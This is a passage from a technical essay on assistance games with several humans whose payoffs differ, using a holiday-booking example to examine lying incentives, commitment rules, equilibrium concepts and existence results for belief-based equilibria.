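Ann's average payoff in the equilibrium is half what it would be under the coordinator's plan. She loses only when she is rigid, because she tells the truth and isn't believed. If someone offered her the coordinator's plan before she knew her type, and she expected the equilibrium otherwise, she would gladly accept. So agreement in advance, the first half of premise 5, is still possible here, but the second half fails as soon as Ann learns that she is flexible.

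To check that the difference in payoffs is responsible, suppose Ann received the sum instead of her own utility and nothing else changed. A flexible Ann would then get 4 for the truth and 3 for the lie, and a rigid Ann would get 3 for the truth and 2 for the lie. Both would be honest, and the plan worth 3.6 would be an equilibrium. Always booking the lake would still be an equilibrium too. As Garrido-Merchán explains, any equilibrium of a game without messages remains an equilibrium when the players can send messages that don't directly affect payoffs, because the listener may ignore them and the speaker then has no reason to make them informative.

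Whether disagreement gives Ann a reason to lie depends on what the other person wants. If Bob cared only for the sea, with utilities (0, 2, 0), the mountains would have the highest sum for both of Ann's types, so she would gain nothing from a false message.

Fickinger and colleagues found the same dependence in a simulation. Two humans each demonstrate a route on a 5 by 6 grid, where three features determine the rewards. The assistant infers a single reward function from both routes and acts on it. The second human puts weights of 0.9, 1 and 0 on the three features. She does best by taking the route she would have taken anyway when the first human cares only about the first feature, but by taking a different route when the first human cares only about the third.

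Their follow-up paper explains how Ann can find such a route. The assistant's inference method makes it match the average of the demonstrations. Suppose Ann wants the assistant to spend 15 steps on a certain kind of cell, and Bob's demonstration spends 5 there. Ann should then demonstrate 25, since (25 + 5) / 2 = 15. This exactly cancels Bob's influence, provided the grid allows such a demonstration. Ann can calculate it quickly, so the difficulty of the calculation won't protect the assistant. A theorem by Allan Gibbard implies that almost any decision rule is open to some manipulation of this sort.

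### Why one objective is not enough

One might object that the assistant still has a single objective, the sum of the humans' rewards, so its problem should still be a POMDP if the humans count as part of its environment.

Some problems in which humans disagree still reduce to an MDP or a POMDP. In *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, an agent maximises the summed payoffs of several principals in an MDP. The principals have different preferences but take no actions, so none of them can work against the plan. The reduction also works if the humans act according to fixed policies, since the assistant then faces an MDP, or a POMDP if those policies depend on something it can't observe. The definition of a best response in *AssistanceZero* likewise takes the human's policy as given.

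In a multi-principal game, the humans choose their policies with the assistant's policy in mind. To write the assistant's problem as a POMDP, we have to assume what the humans will do, but they may change their behavior in response to the policy that solves the POMDP, which would make the assumption wrong.

Suppose the designer of the holiday assistant guesses that Ann is honest. The best policy is then to trust her, and the POMDP predicts a value of 3.6. Once Ann understands how the assistant works, she always says "rigid", and the actual value is 3.

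Suppose the designer guesses instead that Ann always says "rigid". The best policy is to answer "rigid" with the lake, for a predicted value of 3.2. But under this guess the assistant never hears "flexible", so every response to that message has the same value in the POMDP. If the solver happens to choose the mountains as the response, both of Ann's types will start saying "flexible", and the value will fall to 3 again. The prediction is right only if the assistant's response to "flexible" gives Ann no reason to say it, and nothing in the POMDP ensures that.

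In a game with one human, her policy also depends on the assistant's, since she teaches only if she expects the assistant to learn. Malik and colleagues acknowledge that this prevents them from simply treating her as part of the environment. Their modified update instead calculates her best reply to each of the assistant's plans, and it keeps the best plan because her best reply is also best for the assistant.

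With the holiday assistant, this last step fails when the plan is to trust Ann. If she is flexible and shares the assistant's payoff, her best reply is to tell the truth, which is worth 4 to both of them. If she has her own payoff, her best reply is to lie, which is worth 3 to her and only 3 to the group. An algorithm could keep two sets of values, one to predict Ann's reply and one to score the plan, but it would then be solving a different problem, in which the assistant commits to a plan and Ann responds.

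Commitment of this kind is plausible for an assistant, because someone can program it and publish the program. With a shared payoff, it would also be enough. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues point out that in games of common interest, the best equilibrium is also the one that either player would reach by committing first. With different payoffs, commitment helps but doesn't recover everything. Suppose the assistant binds itself to the following rule:

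- If Ann says "flexible", book the lake.
- If Ann says "rigid", book the mountains with probability 2/3 and the sea with probability 1/3.

A flexible Ann gets 2 from the truth and 2/3 × 3 = 2 from the lie, so she has no reason to lie. A rigid Ann gets 2 from the truth and 0 from the lie. If both are honest, the sum averages 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × (2/3 × 3 + 1/3 × 2), or about 3.47. No other rule does better, but this is less than the coordinator's 3.6. The missing 0.13 is lost because the assistant must sometimes send a rigid Ann to the sea to keep a flexible Ann honest. The assistant must also be committed to this rule, because once Ann has said "rigid", it would rather book the mountains for certain, and a flexible Ann who expects it to do so will lie.

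Without commitment, the players' common information is still useful, but it leads to a game rather than a POMDP. *Nash Equilibria for Stochastic Games with Asymmetric Information* (Nayyar, Gupta and colleagues, 2012) extends the method behind the coordinator to players with different payoffs. It converts a game in which the players know different things into an equivalent game in which they all have the same information. Under certain conditions, an algorithm can then work backwards from the last step, as it would in a POMDP, but at each step it has to find an equilibrium of a one-stage game instead of a maximum.

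Complete conflict would be easier to handle in one respect. *Non-Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) studies two players with exactly opposed payoffs, only one of whom knows the true objective. Since one player's gain is always the other's loss, a single number describes the outcome for both, and a recursive formula gives the value of the game. No single number describes the outcome for both Ann and the assistant. They want the same trip when she is rigid and different trips when she is flexible, and the assistant can't tell which she is.

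## What an optimal policy can mean when payoffs differ

When the humans' payoffs differ, a joint policy (a set of policies, one per player) has a separate value for each human, and game theory has several criteria for choosing among joint policies. An optimal joint policy meets all of these criteria when the players share a payoff, but no joint policy meets them all in the holiday example.

### Notions that come apart

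Three definitions of optimality compare joint policies as if one planner could choose for everybody. A joint policy is best for everyone if no other gives any human a higher payoff. It is Pareto-optimal if no other gives one human a higher payoff without giving another a lower one. It maximises welfare if no other has a higher sum of the humans' payoffs. When all the humans share the same payoff, the three definitions pick out the same policies.

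Under three other notions, the players choose for themselves. A best reply is a policy that gives a player the highest payoff while the other players' policies stay fixed. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's policy is a best reply. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a joint action from a distribution that everyone knows and privately recommends to each player their part of it. Each player must do best by following their recommendation, given what it reveals about the others' recommendations.

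The table below applies these notions to five plans for Ann and Bob. The committed rule is the one from the previous section, which sends a rigid Ann to the sea a third of the time.

| Plan | Ann | Bob | Sum | Best for | Pareto-optimal | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the mountains | 3 | 0 | 3 | Ann | Yes | No |
| Coordinator's plan | 2.4 | 1.2 | **3.6** | Neither | Yes | No |
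| Committed rule | 2 | 1.47 | 3.47 | Neither | Yes | No |
| Always the lake | 1.2 | 2 | 3.2 | Bob | Yes | Yes |
| Always the sea | 0 | 2 | 2 | Bob | No | No |

Pareto optimality excludes only the last plan, because the lake gives Ann more and Bob no less. To choose among the other four, a designer has to decide how much Ann's utility counts relative to Bob's. If Ann's counts less than 2/3 as much as Bob's, always booking the lake has the highest weighted sum. If it counts between 2/3 and 2 times as much, the coordinator's plan does, and if it counts more than twice as much, always booking the mountains does.

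The equilibrium in this example is Pareto-optimal, but not every equilibrium is. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Defecting is the best reply to either action, so the only equilibrium gives each player 1. As Garrido-Merchán points out, a designer who asks for an equilibrium in this game has chosen a total payoff of 2 over a total payoff of 6.

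Nash equilibrium also puts few limits on responses to messages that nobody sends. Suppose Ann always says "rigid", and the assistant books the lake but would answer "flexible" with the sea. This is a Nash equilibrium, although the sea isn't the assistant's best booking under any belief about Ann. A perfect Bayesian equilibrium excludes such responses. It requires each player's policy to be best given that player's beliefs at every point, including after unexpected messages, and beliefs to follow from the policies by Bayes' rule where the rule applies. The example becomes a perfect Bayesian equilibrium if the assistant would answer "flexible" with the lake too.

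Mediators can help in some games. In Garrido-Merchán's version of "chicken", two drivers each get 6 if both swerve and 0 if both go straight. If only one swerves, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 7. The best Nash equilibrium gives them an expected total of 9.33. A mediator can raise this to 10.5 by telling both to swerve half the time and otherwise telling one driver, chosen with equal probability, to swerve and the other to go straight. A driver told to swerve infers that the other will swerve with probability 2/3. Obeying is worth 2/3 × 6 + 1/3 × 2 = 4.67, and going straight is worth 2/3 × 7 = 4.67, so the driver has no reason to disobey. A driver told to go straight knows that the other will swerve, so obeying gives 7 and swerving gives 6.

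A mediator can't help Ann and the assistant. The assistant would ignore a recommendation to book the sea, so only the mountains and the lake remain. Both of Ann's types would pick whatever message makes the mountains most likely, so both get the mountains with the same probability q. The expected sum is therefore 3q + 3.2(1 − q). The assistant can get 3.2 by ignoring the mediator and always booking the lake, so it obeys only if q is zero. The same argument holds if Ann reports her type to the mediator in confidence.

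Saying that optimal policies "may not exist" in such games can mean several things. The simplest is that no joint policy is best for every human. Ann's average is 3 only if the assistant always books the mountains, and Bob's is 2 only if it never does. Each of them still has a best plan, and so does the coordinator, who can compare the nine ways of assigning one of three trips to each of Ann's two types. Different payoffs don't always rule out a shared best plan. If Bob valued the mountains at 1 and the other trips at 0, his utilities would still differ from Ann's, but the mountains would be best for both.

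### A value that can be approached but not reached

An optimal policy can also be missing in the mathematical sense, where the assistant can get as close as it likes to some value without reaching it. Suppose the assistant follows the committed rule but, when Ann says "rigid", books the mountains with probability p instead of 2/3, and the sea otherwise. A flexible Ann gets 2 at the lake by telling the truth and 3p by lying, so she is honest as long as p is below 2/3. A rigid Ann has no reason to lie. The expected sum is then

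0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × (3p + 2(1 − p)) = 3.2 + 0.4p.

If p is above 2/3, both types say "rigid" and the sum is only 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p.

| p | What a flexible Ann says | Expected sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | "Flexible" | 3.44 |
| 0.66 | "Flexible" | 3.464 |
| 2/3 | Either | 3.467 or 2.667 |
| 0.7 | "Rigid" | 2.7 |
| 1 | "Rigid" | 3 |

When p is exactly 2/3, a flexible Ann is indifferent between lying and telling the truth. If she lies whenever she is indifferent, the assistant can bring the sum arbitrarily close to 3.467 but never reach it, because the sum rises as p approaches 2/3 and then drops by 0.8 at 2/3.

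In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits first and a follower then replies. The usual convention, called strong or optimistic, is that an indifferent follower does what the leader prefers. Under this convention a flexible Ann tells the truth at p = 2/3, and the maximum exists because a reply that is best for every p below 2/3 is still among the best replies at 2/3. More generally, *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* (2026) proves that an optimal commitment always exists under the optimistic convention when both sides have finitely many actions. Under the pessimistic convention, in which ties go against the leader, an optimal commitment may not exist. The paper gives an example with two actions per player in which the leader can approach 1/2 but not reach it.

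The choice of convention usually matters little in practice. *Pure or Unstable* (2026) restates von Stengel and Zamir's theorem that, for most choices of payoffs, the leader can get as close as it likes to the optimistic value even if the follower breaks ties unfavourably. In our example, the assistant loses less than 0.003 by choosing p = 0.66. But the assistant has to know Ann's utilities accurately. If a flexible Ann valued the lake at 1.9 instead of 2, she would get 1.98 by lying, and the sum would fall to 2.66. A designer who is unsure of Ann's utilities should leave a wider margin.

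Ties cause no such drop when Ann shares the assistant's payoff, because two replies that are equally good for her are equally good for the assistant.

### Equilibria in finite games

Without commitment, the assistant's policy, like everyone else's, has to be a best reply to the other players' policies. Suppose the game has finitely many states, actions and types and ends after a fixed number of steps. Each player then has finitely many deterministic policies, and we can treat choosing one as a single move. John Nash proved in 1950 that every such game has an equilibrium if the players may randomise. Randomising is sometimes necessary. If one player wants two coins to match and the other wants them to differ, one player can always gain by switching when both choose deterministically.

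The CIRL game has no fixed end, so showing that an equilibrium exists requires a further argument. He and Sun (2020) credit Fudenberg and Levine with proving existence in 1983 for infinite games with finitely many actions, provided the game is continuous at infinity. This means that events far enough in the future have almost no effect on payoffs today. Discounting ensures this when rewards are bounded. For example, with rewards between 0 and 3 and γ = 0.9, all steps after the first 100 add at most 0.9¹⁰⁰ × 3 / 0.1, or about 0.0008, to today's payoff.

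Fudenberg and Levine (2008, first published 1983) show in *Subgame–Perfect Equilibria of Finite– and Infinite–Horizon Games* that equilibria of the infinite game are limits of approximate equilibria of games cut off after finitely many steps. They extend the result to sequential equilibrium, a stricter form of perfect Bayesian equilibrium that also restricts what players may believe after unexpected moves. This extension matters here because the humans have private types.

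*Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (2025) proves that an equilibrium exists in a discounted game with finitely many actions and signals, in which the players forget nothing. The proof cuts the game off after finitely many steps. Each shortened game has a sequential equilibrium, and as the cutoff moves later, some sequence of these equilibria converges at every finite history. If a player could gain by deviating from the limit, they could also gain by deviating for finitely many steps, and therefore in a long enough shortened game. This is impossible because the players in that game are already in equilibrium. The same reasoning shows that a multi-principal assistance game with finitely many states, actions and types always has an equilibrium, although the policies may depend on the entire history.

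The guarantee doesn't extend to every game with infinitely many types. *A Game with No Bayesian Approximate Equilibria* constructs a game with private information in which no set of measurable policies (ones regular enough for their expected payoffs to be defined) comes close to an equilibrium. A designer who models θ as a continuous quantity can avoid this problem by dividing its range into a finite grid, though this loses some precision.

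### Policies that depend only on the current state

With one human, the assistant can act optimally using only the current state and its belief about θ. When payoffs differ, an equally simple solution would be a stationary equilibrium, in which every player's action depends only on the current state.

Stationary equilibria always exist in discounted games with finitely many states if everyone can see the state. *The Complexity of Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Jin, Muthukumar and Sidford, 2022) attributes this result to 1964 papers by Fink and Takahashi. *On the Complexity of Computing Markov Perfect Equilibrium in General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Deng, Mguni and colleagues, 2021) proves it using a rule for revising policies. In each state, the rule raises the probability of every action that would do better than the player's current policy, then rescales the probabilities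 so they sum to one. The revised policies vary continuously with the original ones, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem the rule leaves at least one set of policies unchanged. In that set, no action does better than the current policy in any state, so it is an equilibrium, though finding it can be very hard.

This proof doesn't cover an assistant that acts on its belief, because beliefs form a continuum.

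Stationary equilibria can fail to exist in games with a continuum of states. *Discounted Stochastic Games with No Stationary Nash Equilibrium* (Levy, 2013) proves this with an example. Each state contains an infinite sequence of plus and minus signs, and every step deletes the first sign. One player acts at a time. If the first sign is a plus, she wants to match the action she expects from the next player, and if it is a minus, she wants to do the opposite. In this game, no measurable policies based only on the current state form an equilibrium, even approximately.

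Levy's paper had a second example, meant to show that the problem persists when the transitions are smoothly random, but McLennan found a serious error in it. Levy and McLennan (2015), in *Corrigendum to "Discounted Stochastic Games with No Stationary Nash Equilibrium"*, replaced it with a new one. In the new game, the state is a number between 0 and 1. At each step, either the game ends or the state moves to a random larger number. The payoffs depend on the state through a curve as jagged as a Brownian path. This game has no stationary equilibrium for any discount factor, so the paper's conclusion stands. It does have approximate stationary equilibria, which an earlier theorem guarantees for games with this kind of smooth randomness.

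The two counterexamples rule out a general theorem that games with a continuum of states have stationary equilibria, but they don't settle the question for games whose states are beliefs. In both examples, the players see the state directly rather than updating a probability by Bayes' rule. Bayesian updating gives a game more structure, so a game whose states are beliefs might still have a stationary equilibrium.

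The known positive results don't settle this either. Saldi, Arslan and Yüksel (2024), in *General-Sum Markov Games with Borel Spaces*, prove that approximate stationary equilibria exist if, among other conditions, the probability of every set of next states changes continuously with the current state. Beliefs generally violate this condition. For example, the sensor from the first section names the correct room 85 percent of the time. If the current belief is exactly 0.5, the next belief is 0.85 with probability 1/2. If the current belief is 0.501, the next is either 0.8505 or about 0.15, so the probability of exactly 0.85 drops to zero. With a shared payoff, it is enough to meet the weaker condition that nearby states lead to nearby next states, as they do here.

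Knowing the starting belief can help guarantee that a stationary equilibrium exists. Renault and Ziliotto's *Hidden Stochastic Games and Limit Equilibrium Payoffs* (2014) studies games in which no player sees the state and all receive the same signals, so they always share one belief. With finitely many actions and signals, only countably many beliefs can follow from a given prior. Levy cites an earlier theorem that guarantees stationary equilibria for countably many states, and Renault and Ziliotto state that their games have stationary equilibria in beliefs.

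An assistance game differs because Ann knows her type, so the assistant's belief depends on how she chooses her messages. If a flexible Ann says "rigid" with probability x, then after hearing "rigid" the assistant believes she is flexible with probability 0.6x / (0.6x + 0.4), which ranges from 0 to 0.6 depending on x. The possible beliefs therefore form a continuum even from a known prior, and the argument for countably many states no longer applies.

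### Several equilibria and no common ranking

Existence theorems also don't tell us which equilibrium the players will reach. Suppose Ann and Bob now have to approve a trip before the assistant can book it. Each privately approves either the mountains or the sea, and if they choose differently they stay at home and get nothing. The mountains are worth 3 to Ann and 1 to Bob, and the sea is worth 1 to Ann and 2 to Bob. As in the battle of the sexes, there are three equilibria:

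| Equilibrium | Ann | Bob | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both approve the mountains | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Both approve the sea | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Ann approves the mountains with probability 2/3, Bob with probability 1/4 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 1.42 |

If Ann and Bob shared a payoff, they would agree on which equilibrium was best, but here they agree only that the third is worst. The assistant could publicly recommend the mountains, and Bob would go along if he expected Ann to do so, since he gets 1 by complying and 0 by refusing. Recommending the sea would work in the same way, so the assistant needs a reason to choose between them. If it maximises the sum of payoffs, it picks the mountains. If it cares most about the worse-off person, it does better to announce the result of a lottery that picks the mountains with probability 1/3, which gives Ann and Bob 5/3 each on average. The welfare function therefore also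 determines which equilibrium the assistant should try to bring about.

The price of stability is the highest possible welfare divided by the welfare of the best equilibrium, and the price of anarchy is the highest possible welfare divided by the welfare of the worst. Here they are 4/4 = 1 and 4/1.42, or about 2.8, so a good recommendation could recover all the welfare that bad coordination would lose. In the original holiday example, both ratios are 3.6/3.2 = 1.125. Choosing a different equilibrium can't raise welfare there, because every equilibrium leads to the lake.

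Repeating the game adds many more equilibria. Suppose Ann and Bob face the same approval decision every year. Ann can secure an average of 0.75 whatever Bob does, and Bob can secure 0.67 whatever Ann does. Fudenberg and Maskin proved a "folk theorem" for discounted games, which implies that if the players are patient enough, any achievable pair of average payoffs above these levels can arise in equilibrium. The players can sustain these payoffs by punishing anyone who departs from the agreed pattern. Their combined payoff could therefore average anything from just over 1.42 to 4.

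The equilibria can also change abruptly with the players' patience. Renault and Ziliotto construct a two-player game with 13 states and payoffs between 0 and 1 in which the players share all their information. Every equilibrium gives each player between 0.25 and 0.35 for some discount factors arbitrarily close to 1, and between 0.65 and 0.75 for others also arbitrarily close to 1. Knowing that the players are very patient is therefore not enough to predict even roughly how well they will do.

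## Why the assistant's beliefs depend on the humans' strategies

As in the office-supplies game, what an assistant should infer from an action depends on the human's policy, because the policy determines the likelihoods in Bayes' rule. If she changes her policy, the same action can become evidence for something else.

In the holiday example, where Ann is flexible with probability 0.6 and a rigid Ann always says "rigid", that message can support several beliefs:

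| How often a flexible Ann says "rigid" | Belief that she is flexible after "rigid" | Best booking |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | Mountains |
| Half the time | 3/7, or about 0.43 | Mountains |
| Two thirds of the time | 0.5 | Mountains or lake |
| Always | 0.6 | Lake |

The assistant hears the same word in every row. As long as a flexible Ann lies less than two thirds of the time, saying "rigid" gets her the mountains, so she would gain by lying every time. But if the assistant expects her to lie every time, it books the lake. So we can't work out the assistant's belief and Ann's policy separately, because each depends on the other.

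The assistant's belief also depends on the human's policy in the one-human game. This causes no problem there because the coordinator chooses the human's table of actions, the assistant uses that table in Bayes' rule, and the human has no reason to use a different one.

In their paper on games with differing payoffs, Nayyar and colleagues show where this argument relies on the shared payoff. If all players can see which tables the others are using, they can update their beliefs without guessing, and a team can find its best plan. If the tables are then hidden again, each player can assume that the others are using the ones in the plan. As long as everyone follows the plan, hiding the tables changes nothing, so the team still gets its highest possible payoff. But an equilibrium also depends on what happens when a player departs from the plan, and a hidden departure has different effects from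 a visible one.

Suppose that, before learning her type, Ann chooses a table that assigns one message to each type. If the assistant can see the table, always saying "rigid" gets her the lake, for an average of 1.2, while the honest table gives her 2.4. If the assistant sees only the message and assumes the honest table, always saying "rigid" gets her the mountains, for an average of 3. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium when the table is visible, but not when it is hidden. If a flexible Ann lies in secret, she knows that the assistant now gives her true type a probability of zero.

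### Perfect Bayesian equilibrium

When beliefs and policies depend on each other, a solution has to specify both. In a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, each policy is optimal given the beliefs, and the beliefs follow from the policies by Bayes' rule where it applies. Bayes' rule doesn't determine beliefs after an action that has zero probability under those policies.

In one equilibrium, both of Ann's types say "rigid" and the assistant books the lake whatever it hears. Because Ann never says "flexible", Bayes' rule would divide zero by zero after that message, so we have to choose the probability the assistant would then assign to her being flexible. It must be at least 1/2, because with a lower belief the assistant would book the mountains after "flexible", and both types would start saying it. The equilibrium therefore depends on a belief that nobody can check by observing play.

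*Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information* (Ouyang, Tavafoghi and Teneketzis, 2015) adds the restriction that, even after an unexpected action, a player may not give positive probability to something that no policy could have brought about. Other definitions restrict these beliefs further, and the differences can affect what the players do. *Information Compression in Dynamic Games* (Tang, Subramanian and Teneketzis, 2024) gives an example with two players. The first can take 0.2, in which case the second loses 1. Both then choose one of the numbers −1, 0 and +1 at the same time, and the first player loses 1 if they choose the same number. The second player gets 1 if she chooses 0 or if her number matches the first player's private type, which is −1 or +1. She has also privately tossed a coin marked −1 and +1, but the payoffs do not depend on the result.

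To deter the first player from taking the 0.2, the second player has to choose each of −1, 0 and +1 with high enough probability that he can't avoid a match. But choosing 0 always gives her 1, so she is willing to choose +1 only if she is certain that his type is +1, and −1 only if she is certain that it is −1. She can't be certain of both, so no single belief makes her willing to mix all three numbers.

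The weakest version of perfect Bayesian equilibrium avoids this problem. If the first player unexpectedly takes the 0.2, the second may believe that his type matches her coin. She then chooses the number on the coin with probability 2/3 and chooses 0 otherwise. He can't see the coin, so he expects her to choose each of its numbers with probability 1/3. He therefore expects to lose 1/3 by taking the 0.2, so he leaves it. Sequential equilibrium rules this out because it requires her to hold the same belief about him however the coin landed.

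### When beliefs don't depend on strategies

Some games avoid the circle altogether. Nayyar and colleagues divide what each player knows into common information, which everyone has, and private information. They assume that the players never forget common information, and that each player's private information changes only with her own actions and observations. The common belief π is a probability distribution over the state and everybody's private information, given the common information. With two players, it changes according to

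π_{t+1} = F(π_t, γ¹_t, γ²_t, z_{t+1}),

where γ¹ and γ² are the players' prescriptions and z is whatever has just become common information. Their main assumption is that the prescriptions drop out of this formula, which leaves

π_{t+1} = F(π_t, z_{t+1}).

In other words, any two sets of policies that could have produced the same common history must lead to the same belief.

Nayyar and colleagues then replace the single coordinator with several imagined planners, one for each player. Every planner sees only the common information and chooses prescriptions for its own player. Under the assumption, we can find an equilibrium by working backwards:

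1. At the last step, take each possible belief π and treat the situation as a game played once, with the private information drawn from π. Find an equilibrium of this one-stage Bayesian game and record each player's expected payoff.
2. Go back one step. Each player's payoff is now the immediate reward plus the payoff recorded for the belief that comes next. Find an equilibrium for each possible belief again.
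3. Continue until the first step.

With finitely many actions and observations, each one-stage game has an equilibrium if the players may randomise, so the procedure can always continue. This relies on the assumption that beliefs don't depend on prescriptions, which lets a player choose the best action for each piece of private information separately. Otherwise, changing the action for one piece of private information could change everyone's later beliefs, and therefore the value of the actions chosen for all the others.

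In the worked example, two controllers influence a state that is either 0 or 1. One controller sees the state exactly, and the other sees it wrongly a third of the time. After one step, each learns what the other saw and did. The probability that the next state is 1 then depends only on the last state and the last actions, and is always 3/4, 3/5 or 1/2. With two steps, the procedure therefore solves three small games for the last step and one for the first. In the equilibrium it finds, each controller first chooses the opposite of what it sees, and both then choose 1.

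The assumption holds in several kinds of games:

- The players share all their observations and actions after one step. (With a longer delay, it generally fails.)
- All actions are public, one player's observations reach the other immediately, and the other's reach her one step later.
- Only one player affects the state. The other player sees her actions and learns her observations within one step, while his observations reach her after any fixed delay.
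- Each player has a private local state, but chance replaces it at every step in a way that depends only on a public state and public actions.
- Nobody's actions affect the state, and the players don't include their actions in the information they share.
- Everyone sees everything.

In each case, a player's private information soon becomes public or out of date, or the other players don't learn from the actions that depend on it.

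Lasting private types violate the assumption. After Ann says "rigid", the assistant's belief that she is flexible is 0 if she is honest and 0.6 if she always says "rigid". Both policies could have produced that message, so the belief depends on which one she follows. The assumption would hold only if Ann's type became public before the booking or changed to an unrelated one, or if the assistant ignored her message. In each case, the assistant would learn nothing from what she says.

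An assistance game violates the assumption by design, because the assistant is meant to learn a fixed private type from public actions. The fixed type and the public actions are premises 2 and 3 of the one-human result, where they kept the POMDP small. Once the humans' payoffs differ, they also prevent us from using the simpler backward method.

### Solving for beliefs and policies together

Ouyang and colleagues study games in which beliefs depend on strategies. Each player has a local state that only she sees, all actions are public, and the local states evolve independently given those actions. A multi-principal assistance game fits this description if it ends after a fixed number of steps and the humans' types are independent. Each human's local state is then her type, which never changes. Because types are independent and actions are public, Bob and the assistant always have the same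 belief about Ann's type, and she can calculate it.

They look for perfect Bayesian equilibria in which each player's action depends only on her own local state, the public state and beliefs that everyone can calculate from common information. They call these common information based perfect Bayesian equilibria, shortened here to "belief-based equilibria".

Their method also works backwards, but each step is harder. The payoffs at one step depend on the belief at the next, and that belief depends on the prescriptions the players are using now, which are what we are trying to find. So for every step and every possible belief, we have to find prescriptions and an updating rule together, such that the prescriptions are an equilibrium given the rule and the rule follows from the prescriptions by Bayes' rule. Vasal, Sinha and Anastasopoulos developed a similar method in *A systematic process for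 evaluating structured perfect Bayesian equilibria in dynamic games* (2015). They point out that no universal algorithm can separate the calculation of beliefs from that of strategies.

A matching pair may not exist. The usual existence proofs for equilibria require payoffs to change gradually as policies change, and here they can jump. If a flexible Ann says "rigid" with probability 0.66, the assistant's belief after hearing it is just under 1/2, and it books the mountains, which are worth 3 to her. At 0.67, the belief is just over 1/2, and it books the lake, which is worth 2.

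Ouyang and colleagues find similar jumps in a game where two nodes share a channel and each can store one packet. Both nodes score 1 when exactly one of them sends, and a node loses 2 if a new packet arrives while its storage is full. Suppose the first node has a packet, and the second has one with probability 0.5. In the last period, if the common belief that the first node has a packet is just under 2/3, both nodes send whatever they have, and the first node's expected payoff is 0. At 2/3, the second node stays silent and the first node's expected payoff jumps to 1. Despite these jumps, Ouyang and colleagues computed a belief-based equilibrium for two periods of this game.

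Ouyang and colleagues conjectured that a belief-based equilibrium always exists in their general model, but they proved this only for games in which nobody's actions affect the hidden states and a player's private information has no bearing on her own payoff. In those games, the players can ignore their private information entirely. The proof doesn't apply to assistance games, because a human's private type determines her own reward.

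### A counterexample

Tang, Tavafoghi and colleagues (2021) disproved the conjecture with a three-step game in *Dynamic Games among Teams with Delayed Intra-Team Information Sharing*. Tang, Subramanian and Teneketzis later shortened the game to two steps. We can describe their version with a coin.

The coin starts as heads or tails with equal probability, and only the first player sees it. She can leave it or turn it over, and she gets a small bonus, say 0.1, for leaving it. The second player sees whether she turned it, then guesses which side is up. He pays her 2 if he guesses tails and the coin shows heads, and 1 if he guesses heads and it shows tails. He also pays the bonus, so her gain is always his loss.

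This game has exactly one equilibrium. Whichever side the coin starts on, the first player makes it end up heads with probability 1/3. The second player's belief in heads is therefore 1/3 whether or not she turned the coin. On average he loses 1/3 × 2 = 2/3 by guessing tails and 2/3 × 1 = 2/3 by guessing heads, so he is indifferent. But in equilibrium he must guess tails with probability 0.43 if she turned the coin and 0.23 if she left it, because the difference cancels out her bonus. If he guessed tails equally often in both cases, she would no longer be willing to randomise.

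His belief contains everything that matters for his own payoff, but he still has to remember her action, because his choice between two equally good guesses gives her the right incentives. In a belief-based equilibrium, he would have to behave the same way whenever his belief was the same, so this game has none. A team with a shared payoff doesn't have this problem, since two options that are equally good for one member are equally good for all.

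The first player can change the coin, unlike a human's type, but the same failure can occur when private facts are fixed. Tang and colleagues report in the 2021 paper that Maskin and Tirole constructed an example without a belief-based equilibrium in a model where actions are public and each player has a fixed private type. An assistant may therefore need to remember more than its belief about the humans' types, even if it updates that belief perfectly.

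Vasal (2020), in *Existence of structured perfect Bayesian equilibrium in dynamic games of asymmetric information*, argues that belief-based equilibria always exist in a model, but the model includes the coin game, so the theorem can't be correct as stated. The proof takes the limit of a sequence of belief-based policies and assumes that the limit is also belief-based, which it need not be. Two histories can lead to slightly different beliefs, and so to different actions, at every point in the sequence, and the beliefs can become equal only in the limit. The limiting policy then prescribes different actions for the same belief.

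Equilibria always exist in the finite games that Tang, Tavafoghi and colleagues study if the players can use the whole common history, but their policies then have more history to cover with each step. They also identify games in which belief-based equilibria are certain to exist, including those where players can't affect their own payoffs by revealing private information. Assistance games generally fall outside this class. The assistant's payoff depends on Ann's type and Ann's payoff depends on what the assistant does, so she cares what it learns about her. A designer can still look for a belief-based equilibrium in a particular game. The holiday example has one, in which the assistant always books the lake.

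Even when belief-based equilibria exist, they may exclude better outcomes. In another example from Tang and colleagues (2024), the first player can take 1 from the second. The second player then either gives her a reward of 1 or fines her 1, at no cost to himself. If he rewards her for taking nothing and fines her for taking the 1, she takes nothing. But neither player has private information, so the beliefs are the same whatever she does. If he acted only on beliefs, he would have to treat her the same way in both cases, and she would always take the 1.

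*Common Information Based Markov Perfect Equilibria for Linear-Gaussian Games with Asymmetric Information* (Gupta, Nayyar and colleagues, 2014) reaches a similar conclusion for games with linear dynamics and normally distributed noise, in which beliefs don't depend on strategies. If costs are quadratic and certain other conditions hold, there is exactly one equilibrium based on the common belief. The paper shows by example that such games can have other Nash equilibria that its algorithm doesn't find.

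### Beliefs about beliefs

So far, Ann has been able to calculate what the assistant believes about her, because they start from the same prior and the assistant has no private information. Suppose instead that the assistant has a record of Ann's past trips, which she can't see. The record points to "flexible" or "rigid", with these joint probabilities:

| | Record points to "flexible" | Record points to "rigid" |
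|---|---|---|
| Ann is flexible | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Ann is rigid | 0.2 | 0.3 |

An assistant whose record points to "flexible" starts with a belief of 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6 that she is flexible. Without further information, it books the lake. With the other record, its belief is 0.4. The lake is then worth 2.8 and the mountains 3, so it books the mountains.

What Ann should say now depends on what she thinks the assistant's record shows. If she is flexible, she assigns probability 0.6 to the record pointing to "flexible", and if she is rigid, she assigns 0.4. To interpret her message, the assistant needs a belief about this belief. If its record points to "flexible", it expects her probability to be 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. Ann can form a belief about that number too, and so on without end.

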